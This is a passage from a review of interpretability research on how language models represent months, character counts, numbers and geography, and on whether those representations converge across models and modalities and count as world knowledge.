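At the final token, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward block in layer 18. Immediately after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer now worked almost every time. The pattern for ordinary addition was similar, although the search for each task was separate. This suggests that all four tasks combine their inputs at the same point.

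Like Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found the calendar circle at the token that names the starting month or day. At the final token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

They then moved the result of one task into another. When they took the activation for "6 + 8 =" and inserted the part that encodes the sum into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. These transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks, and for months the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy on such questions.

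Transfers in the opposite direction are more revealing. Moving the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because calendar sums are small and the model doesn't represent their hundreds digit. Counting both kinds of answer, over 60% of transfers from months gave the predicted sum, and none made the model name a month.

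Llama still distinguishes sums of 3 and 15 after it has combined the inputs, although both lead to March and would share a point on a twelve-month circle. When Feucht and colleagues moved the representations of the two sums into addition prompts, the two always produced different numbers.

The base-10 sum also helps explain the model's mistakes. The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and most errors came when the count passed December. It also got "twenty months after October" wrong, but transfers from that kind of question still gave the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

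These findings are compatible with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle. Those edits changed the starting day in early layers, before the model combined it with the number of days. The circle can supply the starting day even if the addition happens elsewhere. Similarly, seven separate clusters like those Gupta and colleagues found would be enough to supply a number from one to seven.

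### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. When the model calculates what time it will be four hours after 18:00, each group's outputs add up to a vector pointing at the correct angle for 22.

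This supports a combination of the two accounts of addition. Each neuron seems to follow a simple rule. For example, one responds when an even number and an odd number give an odd sum, and another responds when two even numbers give an even sum. Removing only these two neurons made the model more likely to answer with a neighbouring number. The groups of neurons together calculate the sum's position on several clocks.

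The structure of Llama's feed-forward blocks may help the model add angles, because each neuron multiplies two values. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the interval. The formula for adding angles requires products of this kind. But for ordinary addition, both values depended on both numbers, so we can't match the neurons directly to the terms of the formula.

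The result applies to one model and to questions that require counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as "four months before July", and they didn't work out how Llama turns 14 into February. Their 28 neurons come from one layer and handle sums of numbers up to 100, while Nikankin and colleagues studied 16 layers and four operations. The rest of the network may contain many more separate rules.

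### Counting characters in a line

A model can use a curved representation directly in a calculation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) gives the most detailed example, from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues them has to predict when a line will end. This is hard because the model receives tokens without any indication of their length in characters. In one example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

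A linear probe recovers the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, but the activations lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contain 95% of its variation.

The curve lets an attention head compare the count i with the line width k. How much the head reads from an earlier token depends on the dot product of two vectors, one from each token. The head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that this product is largest when k is slightly greater than i. If the count and width were positions on a line instead, the product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak where they are close.

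Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights perform this rotation. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between a count and a width was at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it was close to 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. The head then reads from the previous line break, where the model stores the width, which indicates that the edge is near. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different rotations together can.

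The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, this boundary scored a place where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't.

The causal tests are consistent with this account. Removing the directions for the character count from one early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Changing the number of remaining characters had the same effect.

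This is better evidence of a method than a successful edit alone, because the heads' weights show how they make the comparison. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model derives one width from several earlier lines of different lengths, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens.

Making a model's activations fit an ideal curve more closely doesn't necessarily make the model better at the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model to break lines. The average error was 4.6 characters after training on the task itself and 7.3 after training the activations to match an ideal helix. Yet the activations fitted the helix better after the helix training, with an R² of 0.34 over a wide range of counts, compared with 0.19 after training on the task and 0.18 before any fine-tuning.

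### Moving along the curve

If a model's activations follow a curve, steering in a straight line will take them off it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They also treated the model's probabilities for the possible answers as a point and drew a second curve through those points.

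They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday, before reaching Thursday. When they moved in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

The table's first two numeric columns show how far the model's outputs strayed from its normal outputs along each route (lower is better). The other two show the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the curve of outputs.

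| Answers | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Correlation, straight line | Correlation, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal. Some of this advantage arises because Wurgaft and colleagues built the curve to pass through the average activation for every answer, so a route from Monday to Thursday goes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday.

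The researchers also ran the test in reverse, which makes the result more convincing. They chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, where the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

The choice of layer limits what these results can show about calculation. In the same model, Feucht and colleagues found that the addition happens at layer 18 and that the answer's calendar circle appears only several layers later. Steering at layer 28 therefore changes an answer the model has already worked out. Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the weekday ring had smoother effects at layer 28 than at layer 2, so the smooth changes may not extend to earlier layers. Wurgaft and colleagues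 leave the steering of intermediate steps in a calculation to future work.

### Influence without a method

Steering can show that a representation influences an answer without showing how the model normally reaches that answer. Suppose a model is asked which month is six months after August, and we edit its activations to change August to September. The answer should move from February to March whether the model rotates a twelve-month circle, adds six and nine in base 10 and converts 15 to a month, or looks up the pair in a memorised table, so a successful edit doesn't show which method the model uses.

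Researchers need a test on which the methods give different results to tell them apart. In one such test, researchers moved the sums 3 and 15 into an addition prompt.

Feucht and colleagues also steered calendar answers with Fourier features learned from ordinary addition, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than usual. They suggest these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Keeping an edited activation on the curve makes it more realistic, but doesn't show which later steps the model would have used without the edit.

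A proposed mechanism can also be tested without editing the model's activations, by using it to predict which text will cause mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the attention heads that count characters from the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs. They predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count.

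The researchers added "@@" to the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads began attending to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

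## Do different models, sizes and modalities arrive at the same representations?

Two models can both encode latitude and still have little in common. One might place cities along a smooth line from south to north, while the other has an unrelated direction for each country, and a linear probe would recover latitude from both. When researchers say that models arrive at the same representation, they may mean any of three things:

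- Probes can decode the same variable from each model.
- The variable has the same shape in each model, such as a ring of months.
- A simple formula, such as a rotation, converts one model's activations into the other's.

There is plenty of evidence that different models represent the same variables for places, dates and numbers, and some evidence that these representations have the same shape. There is almost no direct evidence that a simple conversion can turn one model's representation into another's.

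### Comparing two models

Two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare the distances between items within each model rather than the activations themselves. Representational similarity analysis and CKA use all the distances. Another common measure, *mutual k-nearest neighbours*, uses only the closest items. For each item, researchers find the k nearest items in each model and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all items.

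In the invented example below, each model gives six cities a position on a line.

| City | Position in model A | Nearest city in A | Position in model B | Nearest city in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0 | Stockholm | 0 | Helsinki |
| Stockholm | 4 | Helsinki | 4 | Helsinki |
| Helsinki | 7 | Stockholm | 1 | Oslo |
| Lisbon | 40 | Madrid | 40 | Valencia |
| Madrid | 45 | Valencia | 44 | Valencia |
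| Valencia | 48 | Madrid | 41 | Lisbon |

With k = 1, only Stockholm and Madrid have the same nearest neighbour in the models, so the score is 0.33, compared with 0.2 by chance. With k = 2, the score is 1, because each city's two nearest neighbours are the other two cities in its region. The models therefore group the cities into the same regions but differ in which cities are closest within each region.

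Fitting a linear map from A's positions to B's can miss the same disagreement. The best fit has an R² of 0.98 because most of the variation lies between the two regions.

### Size and training data

The three Llama-2 models allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes. The table gives R² for Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes and the fraction by which unexplained variance fell from the smallest model to the largest.

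| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Fall in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduced the unexplained variance by between a fifth and a half. New York has the largest proportional rise in R² but the smallest fall in unexplained variance, because its R² was so low in the smaller models.

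Accuracy also rose with size across the Pythia models, but we can't join the two families into one curve from Pythia-160M to Llama-2-70B. Llama-2 was trained on far more text, so a single curve would mix the effects of size and training data.

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) ran the world test on many more model families. These included GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which predict the next token, and BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read context on both sides. Accuracy rose with size in both kinds of model, and even very small models produced a recognisable map. But BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size, so size wasn't the only influence. Two multilingual families did worse than similar models, although their training text presumably covered more of the world.

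Larger models also have wider activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues checked for this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy gives the probe no new directions. A better control would be to randomly project the larger model's activations down to the smaller model's width.

None of these families is newer than Llama-2, so the results don't show how the curve continues.

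### Does scale reduce geographic bias?

Godey and colleagues found that larger Pythia models placed locations more accurately on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't shrink significantly. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the error was spread across countries. It is 0 if every country has the same error and approaches 1 if nearly all the error falls on a few countries. The coefficient rose with model size, so they concluded that scale can amplify bias.

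The Gini coefficient can rise even if larger models have smaller errors everywhere. Suppose a small model's errors are 100 in one country and 200 in another, and a large model's are 20 and 60. Both errors fall and the gap between them narrows from 100 to 40, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25 because the second country's error is now three times the first's instead of twice. The rise therefore means that countries with large errors improved proportionally less.

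Pythia's training data is public, so Godey and colleagues could also count country names in a sample of it. Errors were smaller for places in frequently mentioned countries, although the correlation was mild and not significant in the smallest model. A place's population made no difference. Errors were larger for southern places than for northern ones, but this pattern slowly weakened as models grew.

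Some of the inequality may come from the probe. It was trained on places from English Wikipedia, so it had fewer examples from some countries than from others. Ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the average position, which increases errors near the edges of the map. Oceania, one of the worst-predicted regions, is at the edge. Training the probe on equal numbers of places from each country would help separate the model's bias from the probe's.

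### The same waves in almost every model

Numbers allow a wider comparison of architectures. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues distinguish two levels of agreement. In *spectral convergence*, different models' number vectors contain strong waves with the same periods. In *geometric convergence*, a linear probe can also read a number's remainder after division by the period, which for period 10 is the number's last digit.

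To find the waves, they took the vectors e(n) for the numbers 0 to 999 from a model's embedding matrix and calculated, for every frequency ν,

F(ν) = (1/√1000) × Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The squared length of F(ν) gives the strength of the wave. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every system examined, including transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the static embeddings GloVe and fastText.

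The same periods stood out in counts of how often each number appears in the training text, with no model involved. A likely reason is that people prefer round numbers, which makes every tenth number more common. This weakens the finding by Štefánik and colleagues that the strongest frequencies match across models, since these counts could explain part of the match. Their sinusoidal probes are stronger evidence because the probes identified individual numbers that weren't in the training data.

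Fu and colleagues also prove that a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the remainder. Their example places each number on a line:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n)

The table gives some positions when A is 5.

| Number | Position if B = 0.03 | Position if B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35.09 | 185 |
| 38 | 40.09 | 190 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 235 |
| 137 | 35.39 | 685 |

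When B is 0.03, numbers with the same last digit bunch together, and nine cuts in the line separate all ten digits. When B is 50, the numbers are in their ordinary order, so the last digits repeat along the line and a linear classifier can identify the last digit of at most 10.9% of the numbers. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on how far apart the average positions for the ten digits are, and B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

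### What makes the last digit readable?

Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing one factor at a time. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0% and perfect classification is 100%. The first comparison varies the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent architectures, which read text in order while updating a fixed-size memory.

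| Architecture | κ for last digit, Muon optimizer | κ for last digit, AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM | – | About 0% |

The LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, but its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups for different digits overlapped. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, raised its κ to 39%. Word2Vec reached 29% on the same text. These probes read only the embedding matrix, so the original LSTM might compute the last digit in a later layer.

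The second comparison keeps the transformer and the Muon optimizer but removes information from the training text.

| Training text | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45% |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72% |
| Context cut to two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 29% |
| Numbers replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0% |

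The waves were nearly identical in all seven conditions. A model can learn the waves from the frequencies of numbers alone, but it also needs the nearby words and other numbers to learn a readable last digit. No single source of information accounts for the whole result. The surrounding words were enough for a κ of 45% even when two numbers never appeared together in the model's input.

When Fu and colleagues later trained these models on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with random numbers. The readable digits may not be the reason, because randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the model could learn about them from the text.

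In models trained on arithmetic, tokenization affected how numbers were represented. Models trained only on addition learned nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when nine-digit numbers were split into three-digit tokens. When numbers had at most three digits and each was a single token, the waves varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance.

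This is probably because splitting a number into several tokens forces the model to calculate remainders. To add 1,620 and 2,750, it has to produce the last token, 370, which is the remainder when 620 + 750 is divided by 1,000. When each number is a single token, the tokens are arbitrary names, and nothing in the task refers to their digits. Fu and colleagues confirmed the effect on six-digit addition, where the remainders appeared with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit ones.

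They also extended the probe to eight existing models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Parameters | κ, division by 10 | κ, division by 3 | κ, division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9% | −4% | −9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9% | 74% | −10% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9% | 99% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 99.8% | −10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9% | 99% | 84% |

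All eight models encode a number's last digit. They differ in how well they encode remainders that the last digit doesn't determine, and only DeepSeek-V3 clearly encodes the remainder after division by 7. Size seems to help, but the models also differ in training data and architecture, and Mamba-2.8B encodes the remainder after division by 3 better than the slightly larger Llama.

### Converting one model's activations into another's

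*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) is the most detailed study of shared geometry within language models, and it uses general vocabulary. It compared 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. With about 300 words placed in the same sentences, CKA between most pairs of models stayed above 0.7 in nearly all layers.

They also measured how a word's activation moves when the sentence changes, for example from a neutral prompt to one about how the thing looks and feels. They then predicted this movement in model B for a word w they had held out:

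predicted movement of w in B = Σ s_A(w, j) × (movement of j in B) / Σ |s_A(w, j)|

Here j runs over the other words, and s_A(w, j) is how similarly w and j move in model A. If "violin" moves like "piano" and "flute" in A, the method predicts that it will also move like them in B. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities. This shows that relationships between words carry over from A to B, but it is a weaker result than a formula that converts A's activations into B's, because the method needs B's own movements for the other words.

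The higher a model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the more closely these movements matched those of the strongest model (r = 0.78). Size was a much weaker predictor (r = 0.31, not significant). Hu and colleagues accept that better models may simply have better training data. Also, three of their models are not independent of each other, because they are compressed versions of the same parent model.

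*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) explains why different models' representations need not have identical shapes. Stretching a model's activations along some directions and undoing the stretch in the next weights can turn a circle into an ellipse without changing the model's predictions. Picozzi therefore compared the distances between each model's next-token probabilities. Across ten models, these distances agreed more closely (0.88) than the distances between middle-layer activations (0.62).

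None of this tests whether one model's representation of places can be converted into another's. Fitting the conversion on place names would make the test too easy, because any two models with decodable coordinates already share latitude and longitude. A stricter test would be to fit the conversion on ordinary words, apply it to place names, and check whether a latitude probe trained on the first model works on the second without retraining.

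### Text and images

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between images in the vision models become more similar to the distances between those images' captions in the language models. They propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

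Their main comparison between text and images used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and the ten nearest neighbours of each. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with a much larger pool of possible neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

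In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a collection of millions, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a car of the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, agreement between the models stayed stable. Text and vision models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items inside them differently, like the two models of European cities above.

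Longer captions improved the match between language and vision models only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer matched vision models more closely.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions hid part of that trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between MMLU scores and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear content matters more than length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement. This study also measured agreement using ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so it doesn't address the objection that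 the agreement is coarse.

The choice of measure affects the conclusion too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores for the agreement that unrelated data would produce. After the correction, CKA mostly stopped growing with model size, but the agreement measured by neighbour overlap remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is one of the weakest forms of agreement, whereas the original hypothesis is that models share one of the strongest.

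None of these studies directly compares how a text model and a vision model arrange places, dates or numbers. Two models' overall agreement score on captioned images could come entirely from boats, animals and buildings, even if the collection includes many places. A direct test could fit coordinate probes to a vision model's activations for street photographs and to a language model's activations for the names of the same places. It would then compare the predicted distances between places within each country, because the models could easily agree just by recognizing the country.

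### A shared world or shared text?

Models might agree because they learn about the same world, or because they learn from similar text. Liétard and colleagues raised this question in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, noting that models of different languages sometimes have nearly the same structure. The two causes are hard to separate because the world shapes what people write. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that languages and modalities share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

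Shared notation is the better explanation for the periodic code. Quantity doesn't repeat every ten, and Fu and colleagues could change the periods by changing the notation. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none, perhaps because 16, unlike 10 and 15, doesn't split into factors that a model can handle independently.

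Learning about the same places isn't enough for models to form similar maps. The taxi models all learned from the same streets, but only those trained on random walks had good maps. Models can also form a rough map of an invented place, such as Middle-earth, from text about it. The colour results fit this pattern, since Loyola and colleagues found more agreement between languages than with human vision.

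Agreement between text and vision models is better evidence that their representations reflect a shared world. Picozzi compared language models with a vision model trained without any text and found a rank correlation of 0.39, 84% of which remained after controlling for how often words appear together. But people also choose what to photograph, so images and text may both reflect some of the same human habits of attention.

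Hu and colleagues argue that word associations can't explain the similarity between language models, because the models resemble each other more than they resemble Word2Vec or GloVe. This comparison rules out only the simple associations that static embeddings capture. Two language models could both learn the same, much subtler patterns from similar training text.

Picozzi tested the effect of text more directly by training three architectures on pairs of artificial languages with the same word frequencies. The distances between next-token probabilities depended on the language and hardly changed with the architecture. This is partly true by definition, since models that predict the same probabilities must have the same distances between those probabilities. The same result for activations would be more informative.

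Comparing errors would be an easy way to separate the two causes in existing models. If two models learn about the same world from independent text, their maps should agree where they are right, but their errors should be mostly unrelated. If both put the same obscure town 500 km too far east, they probably learned the error from similar text. The comparison would need to correct for errors that the probe causes, such as placing towns too close to the middle of the map.

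A more decisive experiment would train small models on text edited so that distant towns often appear together, while every statement about distance and direction stays true. If a model's internal map placed those towns too close together, that would point to the map being learned from how often towns appear together, while a geographically correct map would show that the model had learned from what the sentences state.

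## Does a decodable map count as knowledge, and can it be separated from what the model says?

In the first version of their abstract, from October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "literal world models". By March 2024, they had softened this to "basic ingredients of a world model". They define a world model as a compact and coherent model of the process that generated the training data. They say that a map and a timeline aren't a dynamic causal model on their own, but conjecture that language models have a fuller causal model that builds on these ingredients.

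Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, replied to the first version that same month. He accepted the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

"Causal" could mean two things here. If a causal model has to represent what causes what, a map doesn't qualify, as Gurnee and Tegmark concede. If the map only has to affect the language model's output, experiments can settle the question, and their edits to single neurons are limited evidence that it does. To be "semantic", the structure must also represent places rather than the words people use for them.

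### Cities in the Atlantic

Marcus points out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, which no competent person would do. But each dot is a probe's estimate, and a probe can put a city in the ocean even if the model doesn't. Suppose the activation at "Birmingham" leaves open whether the city is in England or Alabama. A probe that minimises squared error does best by predicting the midpoint, at about 43° north and 44° west in the Atlantic, even though the model's two candidate cities are both on land.

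He also notes that researchers had recovered geography from word statistics in 2009 and 2017, and doubts that large language models do it any better. Llama-2-7B did do better in later comparisons, with a median error about a fifth of GloVe's. But those comparisons also support his broader point, because a probe can recover much of the geography from word associations alone.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who co-wrote an earlier book with Marcus, raises two further objections. One is that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends don't meet. This is true of the numbers Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict, but it doesn't show how the model arranges longitude.

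Davis's other objection is harder to answer. If the model uses the map, it should misstate the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that the probe places correctly, by an amount that corresponds to the probe's error. Davis would bet heavily that it doesn't.

A correct distance wouldn't prove him right, because the mistake could be in the probe, or the model could have memorised the distance. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the probe's errors predict the errors in stated distances across thousands of places. Both errors might still come from confusion about which city the name refers to, so researchers would also need to edit the encoded position and see whether the stated distance changes.

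Marcus also argues that a real model would support reliable answers to new questions, and cites language models that play chess but make illegal moves. The taxi model made illegal moves despite having an accurate map, so such errors don't prove that a map is missing. But Marcus's main concern is whether people can trust these systems, and an accurate map does little to address that if the system uses it unreliably.

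### Matching the world and exploiting the match

Nicholas Shea and other philosophers have proposed two conditions that make the dispute more precise. First, the relations between a system's internal states must match the relations between the things in the world they stand for. Second, the system's success at some task must depend on this match.

Iwan Williams applies these conditions to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* His standard example of a structure that may meet both is the set of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. Several theories of route planning propose that the brain uses these connections to find the shortest path to a goal. If these theories are right, a rat whose connections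 matched its surroundings less well would choose worse routes.

A match between two structures shows little on its own, because it can occur by chance. Williams notes that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, which would explain nothing about how the frog catches flies.

Word statistics reflect the world, so a structure in a language model that matches those statistics will also match geography, even if only the statistics explain the model's success. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders, but it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

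Williams thinks a model trained only on text could still meet both conditions, but that whether it does depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone wrote about it. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word, but it would be the wrong answer. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when it produces the likely word, because its training rewarded that, whereas a model further trained on human ratings of its answers succeeds partly by being right.

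Raters seldom judge a model on the latitude of a small town, so the later training probably leaves most of any internal map unchanged. This view then has the odd consequence that the same unchanged directions could represent word patterns before that training and places afterwards.

Williams also proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real world or word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. This works only where word statistics differ from the facts. For example, writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. For a map, researchers could move each town's encoded position towards either its true coordinates or the coordinates that GloVe's word vectors predict. Chen and colleagues made only the first kind of edit in their work on GPT-Neo. Williams also faults them for scoring the model against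 the correct country, since the model had no training on human ratings.

### Places, dates and numbers under the two conditions

Representations of places roughly meet the first condition, since Llama-2's activations order places well across the world, though less well within countries. The evidence for the second condition is weak, because moving GPT-Neo's encoded positions towards the truth barely improved its answers. Beckmann and colleagues argue that their taxi model meets both conditions, but they haven't shown that it uses the latitude and longitude a probe recovers from it.

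The case for counting a decodable map as knowledge is stronger for dates. People are ordered roughly by date in the activations, and editing the activations along a birth-year direction shifts the year the model states, though it shifts other quantities too. These experiments didn't test whether a closer match between the activations and real dates makes the model right more often.

Representations of numbers come closest to meeting both conditions. When researchers replaced GPT-J's number activations with points on a helix, its sums matched the substituted numbers only if the helix placed the numbers in their true order, so its success at addition depends on that order being right.

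The octopus argument is also less of a problem for arithmetic. A written sum is right or wrong for the same reasons as any other sum, and "85" is both the correct answer to 38 + 47 and the likely next token. But this also means that success at written arithmetic doesn't show that a model connects numbers with amounts of anything.

### What a probe recovers and what the model answers

An internal map could be separate from a model's words in three ways:

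- Researchers can read it from the activations although the model doesn't state it.
- It guides the model's answers although the model doesn't state it.
- Researchers can remove it and leave the model's language ability intact.

There is plenty of evidence that a map can be decoded from a model's activations, since probes recover locations from bare place names. It is harder to tell whether a probe recovers more than the model can state when asked.

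Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this for the size of numbers. They asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one worked example in the prompt. They also trained a linear classifier to predict which number was larger from the activation at the end of the question. The table compares the accuracy of the classifier with the accuracy of the models' answers, before and after fine-tuning on such questions.

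| Model | Classifier | Answer, one example | Answer, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Instruct) | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |

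Given one example, the models were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 96% for the classifiers. Some of this gap exists because the classifiers trained on many labelled questions. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, whatever its size, so their scores near 50% reflect a failure to follow the task. After fine-tuning, the models' average rose to 92%, and Llama-3.1 became more accurate than its classifier. However, fine-tuning may have taught the models to compare the numbers rather than to report a comparison they were already making. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model whose activations the researchers couldn't probe, answered 94% correctly without fine-tuning.

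The classifier may also do some of the comparing itself. If the final activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the result shows which number is larger. The model would then have encoded both sizes without comparing them.

Yuchi and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. It did about as well as the classifier in three models. In the other four, the classifier was much better on numbers of similar size, which they take as a sign that those models had made the comparison. This is suggestive, but the classifier may have done better because it was trained on exactly this decision, while the ratio probe also had to fit pairs that are far apart.

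A probe can also recover less information than the model uses. Yuchi and colleagues, following Zhu and colleagues, fitted probes to the logarithm of each number separately. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the probes' estimates was no better than guessing which was larger. Yet the models themselves made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, perhaps because they could compare the digits directly.

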